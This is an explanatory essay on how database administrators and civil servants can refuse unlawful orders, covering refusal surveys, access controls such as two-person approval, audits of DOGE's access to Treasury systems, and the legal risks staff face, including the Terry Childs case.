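### What engineers do with their objections

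In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, and what they did about them. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Because the engineers volunteered, the study can't show how often such people refuse, but it is more useful for understanding what happens when they do.

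One engineer refused to rush out an update to hospital software because it would put patients at risk, and told a manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered. Another turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. A third, the only really competent developer on a project, thought that resigning had probably ended it. As the theory of pivotal insiders would predict, the outcome depended largely on how easily the company could find a replacement.

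Engineers also found it easier to object if they had savings or parents who could help, and harder if they had dependants or a work visa. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need the power to resolve problems more than help spotting them.

Miklian and Hoelscher asked 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. Some 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. The question did not specify that the feature was illegal. Escalating may mean only telling a manager, so the share who would refuse outright could be well below 26%.

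### Civil servants and soldiers

Bischoff (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, asked Danish civil servants about situations closer to Dunn's, in which following a political instruction would clearly break the law. As many as one in four would follow it. Civil servants were less likely to resist if they worried about their careers, thought someone else was responsible, or had already experienced political pressure to compromise their standards. An earlier Danish study that Bischoff reviews found that junior staff gave legality less weight than senior officials did, and that agency staff gave it less weight than ministry staff did. That is discouraging for Dunn, because technical staff at an agency control the record.

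Denmark also has little corruption and hires its civil servants on merit, so officials elsewhere may be less willing to resist and may have more reason to be afraid. Brazilian civil servants told researchers about threats and government lawsuits against people who resisted their superiors' demands, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

The survey figures can replace the invented 50% in the earlier arithmetic of refusal. Suppose that each administrator refuses independently, at either the Danish rate of 75% or the Silicon Valley rate of 26%:

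| Who must approve | Order fails at the Danish rate | Order fails at the Silicon Valley rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 24% | 0.1% |
| Two named people | 94% | 45% |

The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that Danish officials are braver than American developers. People may also refuse less often at work than they say they would in a questionnaire. Still, Dunn would be safer with the more compliant group under two-person control (45%) than with the more scrupulous group if any one of five people could act alone (24%). An agency that wants to prevent unlawful orders may get more from changing its software than from improving its staff's ethics.

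Soldiers have a clearer duty to refuse unlawful orders, but many would still obey them. Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law?* reports that 9% of 818 active-duty US troops polled in June 2025 said they would "obey any order". But Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports that only a third to a half said they would disobey specific orders such as torturing prisoners or dropping a nuclear bomb on a city.

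Reminding the troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points, Air Force Times reported. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues would probably not have detected an effect of that size. The reminder was also more specific than the ACM code, because it linked a particular act to the law it would break.

### Refusing an unlawful order and obstructing a disliked one

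Elected leaders have a strong claim to direct the administration because voters chose them and can remove them. A database administrator is unelected and has access to a pension system only in order to run it. If technicians could decide which policies to carry out, elections would matter less. An administrator who blocks one party's programme also sets an example for colleagues who want to block the other party's.

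The case for refusal is that the director's powers come from the law and don't include stopping Dunn's pension, so an administrator who refuses to stop it takes away nothing that voters gave the director. Bischoff quotes the political scientist Richard Mulgan's view that public servants must question requests that might require "illegal or ethically improper actions". "Ethically improper" is much broader than "illegal", and a technician who relied on it, or on the ACM's "public good", could object to almost any harsh policy.

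In *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026) take a narrower position. They want more federal employees to know that a 2017 statute protects those who refuse unlawful orders, but they don't accept disagreement with a policy as a reason to refuse. They add that a body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has the final say on the law, not the employee. This leaves open what an administrator should do before such a body rules.

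An employee who objects to an order does better to name the law it would break than to rely on a general sense that democracy is in danger, because a court can later check the legal claim. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025), a study of Israel, points out that officials in polarised societies disagree about threats to democracy just as other citizens do. Some orders are hard to judge even by their legality. Gotbaum and O'Keefe mention Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor who quit in January 2026 after being told to stop investigating the immigration agent who killed Renée Good. Senior officials can often close an investigation lawfully, so whether such an order is illegal may depend on motives that an employee can't prove.

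It also matters whether the refusal is open. Some of the engineers who wrote to Widder and colleagues resisted in secret. One deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters, and another pretended to finish a task. A written refusal lets the director respond and gives a court something to review, while pretending to comply prevents both. Secrecy may work better, since the Interior officials who objected openly held out for only two weeks and then lost their posts. But an administrator could also secretly obstruct a lawful reform, and nobody outside could tell whether the obstruction was justified.

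Suppose the director gives Dunn's administrator two more orders. Parliament has cut all pensions by 5%, and he wants her to apply the new rate. If she thinks the cut is cruel, she can argue against it, ask for other work or resign, but she shouldn't stay and block it. He also wants her to suspend the pensions of everyone who failed to answer a letter. The agency's lawyers think the law allows this, and a pensioners' charity thinks it doesn't. The administrator can't settle the question herself, but she can ask for the lawyers' opinion in writing and for a two-week delay so that the charity can go to court. The agency can usually recover two weeks of overpayments, while a pensioner whose money is wrongly stopped may fall behind on the rent. If the court upholds the suspensions, she no longer has a legal reason to refuse.

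## Access controls and what auditors found

A professional code works only if an administrator chooses to follow it. An access control makes the database reject a forbidden command, whatever the person typing it thinks of the order. That should help Margaret Dunn, because the director couldn't get the command through by threatening her. However, the person who decides which commands the database rejects usually works for the director.

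### Three controls in software

MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the ideas behind these controls in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued for least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access needed for the job. They also recommended locks that need two keys, like those on a bank's safe-deposit boxes. If different people or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock.

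US federal agencies now choose their controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Least privilege is control AC-6 in Dispel's reprint, *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*. Databases usually implement it with roles. An analyst's role might allow reading the payments table but not writing to it. If the analyst tries to replace Dunn's C with an S9, the database checks the role and returns an error. *AC-6 Least Privilege* includes a stricter option that reserves privileged accounts for particular people or roles.

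STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists separation of duties as control AC-5. Software can enforce part of it by comparing user names and rejecting an approval from the same person who submitted the change.

Two-person control is called "dual authorization", or AC-3(2). According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, each agency chooses which commands require it. In Dunn's agency, the administrator's S9 would wait in a queue. The software would alert a second approver, check that this was a different person with the right role, and only then change the row. The control fails if the administrator can bypass the queue by logging in to the database directly.

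Agencies don't have to use two-person control, even for their most sensitive systems. NIST publishes default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 370 controls in the high-impact set, and AC-3(2), the two-person control, is not one of them. An agency could adopt the whole set and still let one administrator stop a million pensions. NIST also lists two-person approval for deleting backups and wiping storage media, which would matter to Dunn if the director wanted to destroy the evidence.

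NIST suggests that agencies consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation makes sense as a protection against thieves, but it gives the director more people to try. He can wait until two compliant people are on duty, so a rule that requires two named people becomes more like one that accepts any two of five.

### How the Treasury makes a payment

If Dunn drew an American pension, the money would reach her in the following steps, as GAO and Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls* (2026), an audit by the department's inspector general, describe them:

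1. At the agency that owes the money, a data entry operator lists the payments in the Secure Payment System. A certifying officer checks that they are legal and correct, and certifies them.
2. The Payment Automation Manager validates the certified file, screens it for some kinds of improper payment and sorts the payments into groups.
3. The Treasury sends the payment files to the Federal Reserve, which makes the payments, mostly by electronic transfer.
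4. The Central Accounting Reporting System collects the payment records for the government's accounts.

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which runs these systems, disbursed nearly 1.3 billion payments in fiscal year 2025. They were worth over $6 trillion and made up more than 88% of all federal payments.

The first step is a working example of two-person control. The inspector general's auditors sampled 158 payment schedules, which are batches of one or more payments. Where the rule applied, they checked that different people had entered and certified each schedule, and they concluded the controls were working.

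But this control protects the government from paying money it doesn't owe, and does much less for someone the government has wrongly stopped paying. If an administrator at Dunn's agency has changed her code to S9, she never appears on the schedule, and the certifying officer certifies an accurate list of everyone else. Dunn is better protected once the agency has submitted the schedule. An authorised official at the agency must then ask to remove the schedule, and a Fiscal Service official must approve the request, so the director would need the cooperation of someone in another department.

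### What GAO found at the Treasury

In April 2026 GAO reported on how the bureau had controlled DOGE's access to these systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. The auditors selected 15 controls from NIST's catalogue and dropped one because they couldn't tell whether it applied. They compared the access that managers had approved with the permissions each account had, and read the logs of each account's activity. They also interviewed database administrators and security officers. Two DOGE employees, whom GAO calls employee A and employee B, had access in this period, and neither answered GAO's questions.

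The bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 controls:

| Control area | Fully implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrity of systems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five successes were controls that software applies automatically: blocking unapproved programs, restricting removable media, encrypting laptop drives and recording activity. When employee B plugged a USB device into a bureau laptop, the laptop blocked it.

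The access controls depended heavily on officials insisting that newcomers follow the rules. Employee B joined the Treasury on 21 January in a post that the department rated as capable of "inestimable damage" to national security, and received an interim secret clearance the next day. B never completed the required security training. Officials said B hadn't needed to, because B left before the 60-day deadline. Security staff also let B into the payment systems without a signed copy of the bureau's IT rules, because they assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had signed one.

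On 31 January the system administrator gave employee B's account read/write access to the Secure Payment System, which allowed the account to create, change and delete payment data. The bureau corrected the access to read-only the next day. Comments on the access ticket had switched repeatedly between read-only and read/write, and the last level requested before approval was read/write. Treasury officials told GAO that the ticket had confused the administrator. Treasury OIG attributed the mistake to human error and did not count it as a finding.

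Blaming the administrator seems a little harsh, since the last entry on the ticket requested read/write access. The bureau's procedure required system managers and security officers to approve the request, but nobody had to check that the administrator had granted the access they approved.

GAO found no evidence that employee B changed any data. This finding is fairly convincing, because officials said B couldn't use the account until staff provided login details and gave B a guided tour of the system on 5 February, four days after the correction. B resigned on 6 February and lost access the same day. Warren and Wyden wrote that the employee had access to the three payment systems "for over a year", but by GAO's dates it was about a week.

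Employee A had no account on the payment systems but had "over the shoulder" access, which meant asking bureau staff to open any payment system and show particular data. Least privilege limits what an account can do, so it didn't restrict this access. The logs didn't link these sessions to A, so the bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems A had seen. At some point A also took on the delegated duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, the post David Lebryk had held before he left. Staff would then have been showing data to someone with authority over them.

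The one clear breach of the rules that GAO found also began with a request to staff. On 30 January, before employee B could view data in any payment system, employee A asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet of payments by the foreign aid agency USAID, which listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts paid. Employee A forwarded it to B, who emailed it without approval to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration. The file was password-protected, but B put the password in the same email. The bureau had set up its data-loss software mainly to catch personal information going outside the government, so the software didn't stop the email. Officials found the email only when they examined B's laptop after B had left.

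### Ordinary users and exceptional ones

Treasury OIG examined some of the same events and called the bureau's controls "generally adequate". It found that staff had followed the procedures for 19 of 20 users whose access changed between October 2024 and February 2025. The exception was a Treasury employee who skipped the normal onboarding process and got access before receiving the IT rules. The dates and details match those of employee B.

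The two audits conflict less than their headlines suggest, because GAO tested most of the controls on one unusual user, while the inspector general tested them on a wider group. Together, they suggest that the controls worked for most people but failed for a newcomer with powerful backing. One exception in 20 doesn't prove that B skipped onboarding because of that backing, but the backing is the obvious explanation.

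Some lapses had nothing to do with DOGE. The accounting firm KPMG found four users who kept their access to the Secure Payment System for more than two business days after leaving, according to Treasury OIG's *Management Letter for the Deficiencies in Internal Control over Cash Management Systems* (2026). The bureau had removed employee B's access faster than that. Treasury OIG also found that staff had validated 31 of 66 forms appointing people to payment roles despite missing fields, such as a signature or a training date. Two-person control is weaker if nobody has checked that both people are properly appointed.

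GAO made six recommendations, including a check that the access granted matches the access approved. The bureau had not implemented them by September 2026, according to GAO.

### Six agencies and their missing records

The Treasury gave auditors its logs, but the six other agencies in GAO's September 2026 review provided little or no evidence about their controls. GAO reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau documented privacy briefings for six DOGE team members but security training for only four. The Department of Education produced signed copies of IT rules for five of its six DOGE team members. The Securities and Exchange Commission had a background check under way for one person and a 2017 check for another, but did not confirm that the second person had passed.

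The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) provided nothing about its controls. Its general counsel disputed GAO's authority to carry out an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member (its minority-party leader), according to Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. The consumer bureau complained of an "undue burden". Like the Education Department and the securities regulator, it also cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its legal right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained such information from these and other agencies.

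After an 18-month review, GAO couldn't say whether DOGE could alter data at the four agencies that answered its questions about access. An audit is a poor deterrent if the people under scrutiny can decide how much to answer. Still, missing paperwork doesn't prove misuse, and an agency that had followed every rule might withhold records during a lawsuit.

### The National Security Agency after 2013

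The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had more reason than most agencies to restrict its administrators. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists a large number of secret NSA documents. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators that June. In August he said the agency would cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators, largely by automating their work.

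The NSA found these reforms hard to complete. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, or fully introduced the technology to monitor them. In 2018, five years after the announcement, the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA had money, technical skill and a strong motive, so an ordinary benefits agency would probably struggle more.

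The NSA wanted to stop administrators from defying its leaders, but Dunn needs them to be able to defy the director. The same control can affect both aims. Requiring a colleague's approval to copy files stops an administrator from secretly taking documents, but also from quietly copying proof of an unlawful order for an inspector. Cutting the number of administrators also reduces the number of possible witnesses. Going from 1,000 administrators to 100 wouldn't help Dunn much if any one of the 100 could still act alone.

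### Who can authorise an exception

NIST's controls leave agencies to fill in the important details, including which commands need two approvals under AC-3(2) and who may hold privileged accounts. Least privilege depends on what each person's job requires, so a manager can justify giving someone more access by assigning them a bigger job. At the Treasury, DOGE's projects included studying how payments flow through the bureau's systems, which was a reason to read almost anything in them.

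In July 2026, Warren and Wyden asked the Treasury secretary whether write access for employee B would have complied with the department's security rules if the person who requested it had made the request intentionally. If so, the control protected the payment data from a clerical error but not from a deliberate decision.

Suppose Dunn's agency requires two named people to approve every S9. The director could replace one or both of them, remove S9 from the list of commands that need approval, or tell staff to use an emergency account. He might also pick another code, such as S6, for an inadequate address, which would also stop Dunn's pension.

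The agency could block the first of these routes by requiring both approvers to agree to any change to the list of approvers. But if one of them died or resigned, nobody could appoint a successor, and the agency couldn't suspend anyone's pension, however good the reason. It would need a recovery procedure, and whoever controlled that procedure could replace the approvers, so adding controls only changes who makes the final decision.

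These controls are still useful against people with less power than the director. An aide who merely claims to speak for him can't change the list of approvers, and a willing administrator can't stop the pension as a private favour. Even the director would have to turn an informal request into a formal change with somebody's name on it. At Social Security, the official accepted "all risks" of the Numident project in writing, but the project still went ahead.

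### Designs that might hold

The director would find it harder to authorise an exception if someone outside his chain of command had to approve it. In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve a minister's interception warrant before it takes effect. An urgent warrant can take effect at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. An agency could treat emergency accounts the same way, so that urgent changes expire unless an outsider confirms them.

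A suitable outsider is harder to find in the United States. An official in another department would be independent of Dunn's director but not of the president. Inspectors general are formally more independent, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in one night in January 2025. GAO answers to Congress, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that GAO's head could not exercise executive power over budget cuts because Congress could remove him. A law that gave GAO a veto over individual payments might be struck down for the same reason.

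Outside approval would also take a lot of staff time if it covered every case. Suppose an agency makes 20,000 changes to payment status a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The reviews would take about 667 hours a day, or about 83 people working eight-hour days. If only direct database edits and S9 suspensions needed approval, and they made up 1% of the changes, one person could review them in under seven hours. But the director could then avoid outside approval by using S6 through the ordinary form.

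Random checks would close some of that gap, though they would be much more likely to catch a purge than a grudge against one person. An outside reviewer who examined a random 1% of all changes would have only a 1% chance of picking Dunn's case. If the director stopped 100 pensions, the reviewer would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of picking at least one, and with 1,000 it would be almost certain. The reviewer would still have to recognise the suspension as improper, perhaps by checking whether the address was wrong.

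A simpler control would be a compulsory three-day delay before any new privileged account worked, with the agency notifying an outside body of each request. An accidental delay helped prevent harm at the Treasury when employee B was mistakenly given write permission, because B had no login details until after the mistake was corrected. A compulsory delay would give an administrator time to report an improper appointment and a lawyer time to reach a judge. It would also slow repairs to a broken payment system, so the agency would need some emergency accounts that worked immediately, and the director would have an incentive to declare emergencies.

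Tamper-evident logs make unlawful commands harder to hide, though they don't prevent them. For each entry, the software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later deletes the line showing who changed Dunn's C to an S9, the later hashes no longer match. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the agency must regularly send the latest hash to an institution it doesn't control. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a clever attacker could undo records of tampering stored inside the system.

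Hashes take little computing power or storage, and sending them to an outsider reveals nothing useful about pensioners. But they only prove that someone altered the log. They can't restore the missing entry or help an investigator whom the agency won't allow to see the log. Sending a full copy of the log to a court or an auditor as the system writes it would solve both problems, but it would also create a second store of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. Even a complete copy would record only which account acted. If the director told an administrator what to type, just as employee A could ask staff to open a system, the log would name only the administrator.

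## Personal legal risk for staff who comply and staff who refuse

Administrators can face legal risk both for following orders and for locking a director out of a system, but in the United States the second risk is much greater. An investigator who finds an administrator's name in the log will start with her, even if she only followed orders. However, a federal guide lists two prosecutions for disclosing records in breach of the main privacy law, and one ended in acquittal. An engineer who kept San Francisco's network passwords from his managers for 12 days received a four-year prison sentence.

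### Offences by staff who comply

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may do with records about individuals. Its criminal provision, 5 U.S.C. 552a(i), applies to officers and employees who have access to such records through their jobs and willfully disclose them to a person or agency not entitled to receive them. A conviction also requires proof that the employee knew the law prohibited disclosing that specific material, according to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020). The offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $5,000.

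This wording puts the person who grants access at greater legal risk than the person who receives it. If a career administrator creates an account so that a newcomer can read Margaret Dunn's file, the administrator may have disclosed it. The newcomer commits an offence by passing the file on, or by obtaining it "under false pretenses", which carries the same fine.

Prosecutors have rarely used the provision. The Justice Department's overview, updated in October 2022, lists "at least two" prosecutions for unlawful disclosure. One defendant pleaded guilty in 1976. A Colorado court acquitted the other in 1997 because the government had not proved that he acted willfully, which required more than gross negligence. An administrator whose boss had assured her that the newcomer was entitled to the records would have a better defence than one who had merely been careless.

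The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, has heavier penalties. Illegally obtaining information can bring a year in prison, or five years in some cases, such as those involving private gain. The act applies to people who enter a computer without authorisation and to those who exceed their authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. Six Supreme Court justices rejected the government's broad reading of the act, as Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls the new test "gates-up-or-down". A person exceeds authorised access by taking information from files or databases that are off limits to them, but not by misusing a database they are allowed to enter.

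Under *Van Buren*, an administrator with permission to open Dunn's record doesn't exceed her access by looking Dunn up for the director, however bad his reason. The ruling can also help an administrator who objects, because she can read the logs that her job lets her read and report what she finds. Searching the director's mailbox is riskier because the Court left open whether a written rule can limit access or only a technical barrier can. That uncertainty matters most to administrators, whose accounts can get past nearly every technical barrier. How often prosecutors use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against officials is unclear, but *Van Buren* leaves them less room to do so.

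Tax records have stronger protection. Under 26 U.S.C. 7213, willfully disclosing someone's tax return without authority is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Under section 7213A, looking at a return without authority is punishable by up to a year in prison. Congress added that offence in 1997, after an appeals court overturned the convictions of Richard Czubinski, an IRS employee who had browsed the files of people he knew. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, to the maximum five years for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

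Van Buren, Czubinski and Littlejohn all acted without their superiors' approval. Their cases are good evidence that prosecutors will pursue a rogue insider, and much weaker evidence that they would pursue someone who followed orders.

Section 7217 of the tax code gives IRS staff a strong reason to resist pressure from above. It forbids the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general, and willfully failing to do so can bring up to five years in prison. The employee can therefore truthfully tell a superior that keeping quiet would be a crime. The Privacy Act imposes no similar duty to report.

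None of these offences covers entering the S9 in Dunn's record, because stopping a pension doesn't disclose any information. An American prosecutor might instead use 18 U.S.C. 242, which makes it a crime for an official to willfully deprive someone of constitutional rights, here by punishing Dunn for criticising the director. But if the administrator received only a pension number and a code, the prosecutor would struggle to prove that the administrator knew the reason.

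### Which employees need a record

The Privacy Act lets an agency show records about a person, without that person's consent, to its own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". Two questions therefore recur in the lawsuits over DOGE's access to data: whether DOGE's people were employees of the agencies they entered, and whether they needed the records.

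Judge John Bates examined both questions in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued on 31 March. Luke Farritor, a recent recruit to another agency, went on loan to the Department of Health and Human Services on 21 January 2025. On his second day, the department gave him administrator access to a grant payment system that holds grantees' Social Security numbers. Department policy restricted the system to people with a high-level clearance who needed the information for their official duties.

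Ten DOGE staff eventually received 55 grants of access to 19 of the department's systems. The department refused none of their requests, and its chief information officer knew of no reason that would have justified a refusal. The Labor Department refused two requests, one because of ongoing litigation and the other because the system could not provide read-only access.

Officials at both departments testified that the president's executive orders had made DOGE's needs obvious. The health department gave Farritor access to a contracts system on 29 January and said he had needed it to look for waste, fraud and abuse. Bates found that the first order the departments cited for that task came four weeks later, on 26 February. That order covered discretionary contracts and grants, yet in early March the health department gave four DOGE staff access to a repository of Medicare patients' names, diagnoses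 and clinical notes.

Judges in Washington decide whether someone is an agency's employee by looking past the paperwork to what work the person does, where, and who supervises it. One DOGE affiliate had eight appointments at once. Judge Bates thought it implausible that one worker could faithfully serve so many agencies, and more likely that DOGE was in charge. He still ruled for neither side on the access claims, because the government might still prove that software modernisation had justified the access, and because the health department had not disclosed how many agencies each person worked for. He ordered the department to disclose this. He ruled for the government on a separate claim that DOGE had exceeded its statutory powers.

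On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had broken privacy law by giving DOGE access to records on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026). OPM said DOGE was modernising its systems, but could not explain why this required personal information when earlier modernisation projects had not.

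EFF (2026), which represents the workers, published the motion that led to this ruling. In it, the plaintiffs asked Cote to forbid disclosures based on a "need to be prepared" for future events. Almost any technologist might someday need almost any record, so accepting that kind of need would leave little of the Privacy Act's protection. Cote has not yet decided on remedies, which could include deleting any data that DOGE extracted.

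Two other rulings favoured the government without settling whether DOGE needed the data. On 5 March 2026 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected a challenge by unions to DOGE's access to Treasury payment data. The unions had not identified a "final agency action", which the law on challenging agency decisions requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026).

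The Supreme Court's June 2025 order lifting restrictions on DOGE's access to Social Security data carries more authority than any of these rulings. But it was a brief emergency order that applied while the lawsuit continued, and three justices dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025) reports that six months later Cote refused to dismiss the OPM case.

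An administrator who received a DOGE access request in February 2025 could not have known whether the courts would find the access legal. The workers sued OPM that month, and Judge Cote ruled 20 months later that the agency had broken the law. A jury would be unlikely to find that an administrator who had an afternoon to decide knew the access was illegal. Someone at OPM would find it harder to plead ignorance if the agency gave the same access now.

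### Whether anyone has faced charges

These rulings bind agencies. Civil suits under the Privacy Act require a violation by the agency, as the Justice Department's *Judicial Remedies and Penalties for Violating the Privacy Act* explains, so an administrator who creates an improper account doesn't pay the damages. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025) lists the defendants in the OPM case as the agency, its acting director, DOGE's two organisations, the acting head of USDS and Elon Musk. Unless Musk counts as one, none of the technologists who received the accounts was a defendant.

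In April 2026 Judge Cote ordered the government to name 16 DOGE agents in the court record, though their names were already public, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026). NPR reported that the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee has asked former DOGE staff at Social Security to contact the committee.

There appears to be no public report of criminal charges against DOGE members or career staff over DOGE's access to data. Two Democratic congressmen called for a criminal investigation in January 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Larson's *Yes, 'DOGE' did put our Social Security data at risk* (2026). The most serious accusation against an individual is the disputed claim that a former DOGE engineer left with Social Security data on a flash drive. He allegedly told coworkers that he had two restricted databases,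 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even if the claim is true, prosecutors would need evidence that he shared the databases to charge him with disclosure. Otherwise, they would need another charge, such as theft of government records.

Only the Justice Department can prosecute these federal crimes, and it answers to the president. An administrator who carries out the president's wishes is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted while that president is in office. A later administration could usually bring charges within five years of the offence, unless the president had already issued a pardon.

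### Terry Childs and the San Francisco passwords

Terry Childs was San Francisco's principal network engineer. He built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that gave most city departments access to email, databases and the internet. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), all the network engineers could at first see its settings, and an assistant also had the password. By spring 2007, only Childs could administer the network.

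Childs's supervisor, Herbert Tong, knew this was dangerous but worried that Childs would work more slowly if challenged. In February 2008 Tong told Childs to give the assistant access, and Childs refused. Childs had also stored the network's settings only in memory that a loss of power would erase, so restarting a device to reset its password would wipe its settings. When the department warned of layoffs, he told a coworker that he had "the keys to the kingdom". He later said he was joking.

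In June Childs angrily confronted a security manager who had come to inventory the equipment. On 9 July officials told him they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords, while staff listened on a speakerphone, ready to test them. He claimed he no longer had access, then gave false passwords, and said his managers were not qualified to have the real ones. A police inspector warned him that he might be committing a crime. Police arrested him three days later, and he stayed in jail on $5 million bail. On 21 July he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his lawyer.

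FiberWAN ran without an outage throughout the 12 days. But the city could not diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments, and it postponed electrical maintenance because cutting the power might have erased the network's settings. The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 worth of staff time on regaining access.

A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. He received two years for the offence and two more because the damage exceeded $200,000. A judge later ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution.

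Childs argued on appeal that California's computer crime law was aimed at outside hackers and that his dispute with the city was an employment matter. He had told the jury that he was protecting the network, and three experts gave him some support by testifying that it was unwise to give out a password over a speakerphone. But the appeal court held that the offence at issue could apply to an employee with lawful access. The law exempts acts "reasonably necessary" to an employee's work, but the court did not think the exemption could excuse locking out everyone else. It accepted that much ordinary misuse of a work computer is not criminal.

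Childs was not resisting an unlawful order, and even his union representative thought the city had a right to the information. His conviction therefore doesn't settle how a court would treat an administrator who withheld a password to prevent a crime, but it does indicate which kinds of refusal are dangerous. An administrator who declines to type Dunn's S9 leaves the agency in control of its system, and a colleague can still type it, but if she holds the only password and won't give it up, she locks the agency out. The exclusive access that could make her a pivotal insider was also central to the case against Childs.

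California's law favours staff who comply. The offence requires acting "without permission", and the court noted that acts at an employer's request are not criminal under the statute. An administrator can therefore claim permission for following the director's instructions, but not for locking the director out.

Federal law has a similar imbalance. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally damage data or systems without authorisation, even if they were allowed to log in. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who sabotaged his employer's system, although deleting files was part of his job. A federal administrator who wiped a database to keep it from the director could face the same charge.

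### The right to refuse an unlawful order

Federal employees have legal protection for a more limited kind of refusal. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), an agency may not punish employees for refusing an order that would require them to break "a law, rule, or regulation". The provision originally mentioned only a "law", but Congress added rules and regulations in 2017, a year after an appeals court decided that "law" did not include regulations. This helps technical staff because some of the limits they might cite are in regulations. For example, both departments in the Bates case have regulations against disclosures that violate the Privacy Act.

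Staff who refuse an order have weaker protection than whistleblowers. A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows wrongdoing. The text on refusal covers an order that "would require" breaking the law, so an administrator who makes an honest mistake about the law may lose her protection. If she is unsure whether the newcomer needs Dunn's records, reporting the order may be safer than refusing it.

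Enforcement of the protections against retaliation is slow. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the Office of Special Counsel, which can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to suspend or reverse the punishment. If the office hasn't acted after 120 days, the employee can go to the board herself. In early 2025, officials who blocked DOGE held out for one to a few weeks. An administrator might eventually win her job back with lost pay, but the director she refused would have had his access for months. The president also has some power over both bodies, as Trump showed in February 2025 when he dismissed the head of the office and a member of the board.

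Senior staff may not have this protection. Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career jobs that the administration considers policy-related, lets the government dismiss people at will. In June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 employees into it and gave agencies a week to reclassify them (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). By August the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). The underlying rule could eventually cover tens of thousands of people, according to Justice Connection (2026, *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights*), which filed a brief in October supporting a lawsuit against the rule.

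The ban on punishing refusals does not cover jobs exempted from normal hiring rules for their "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The new category uses the same description, so an official who moves into it appears to lose both job security and the statutory right to refuse. A database administrator probably would not count as a policy official, but a chief information officer who might support her refusal could.

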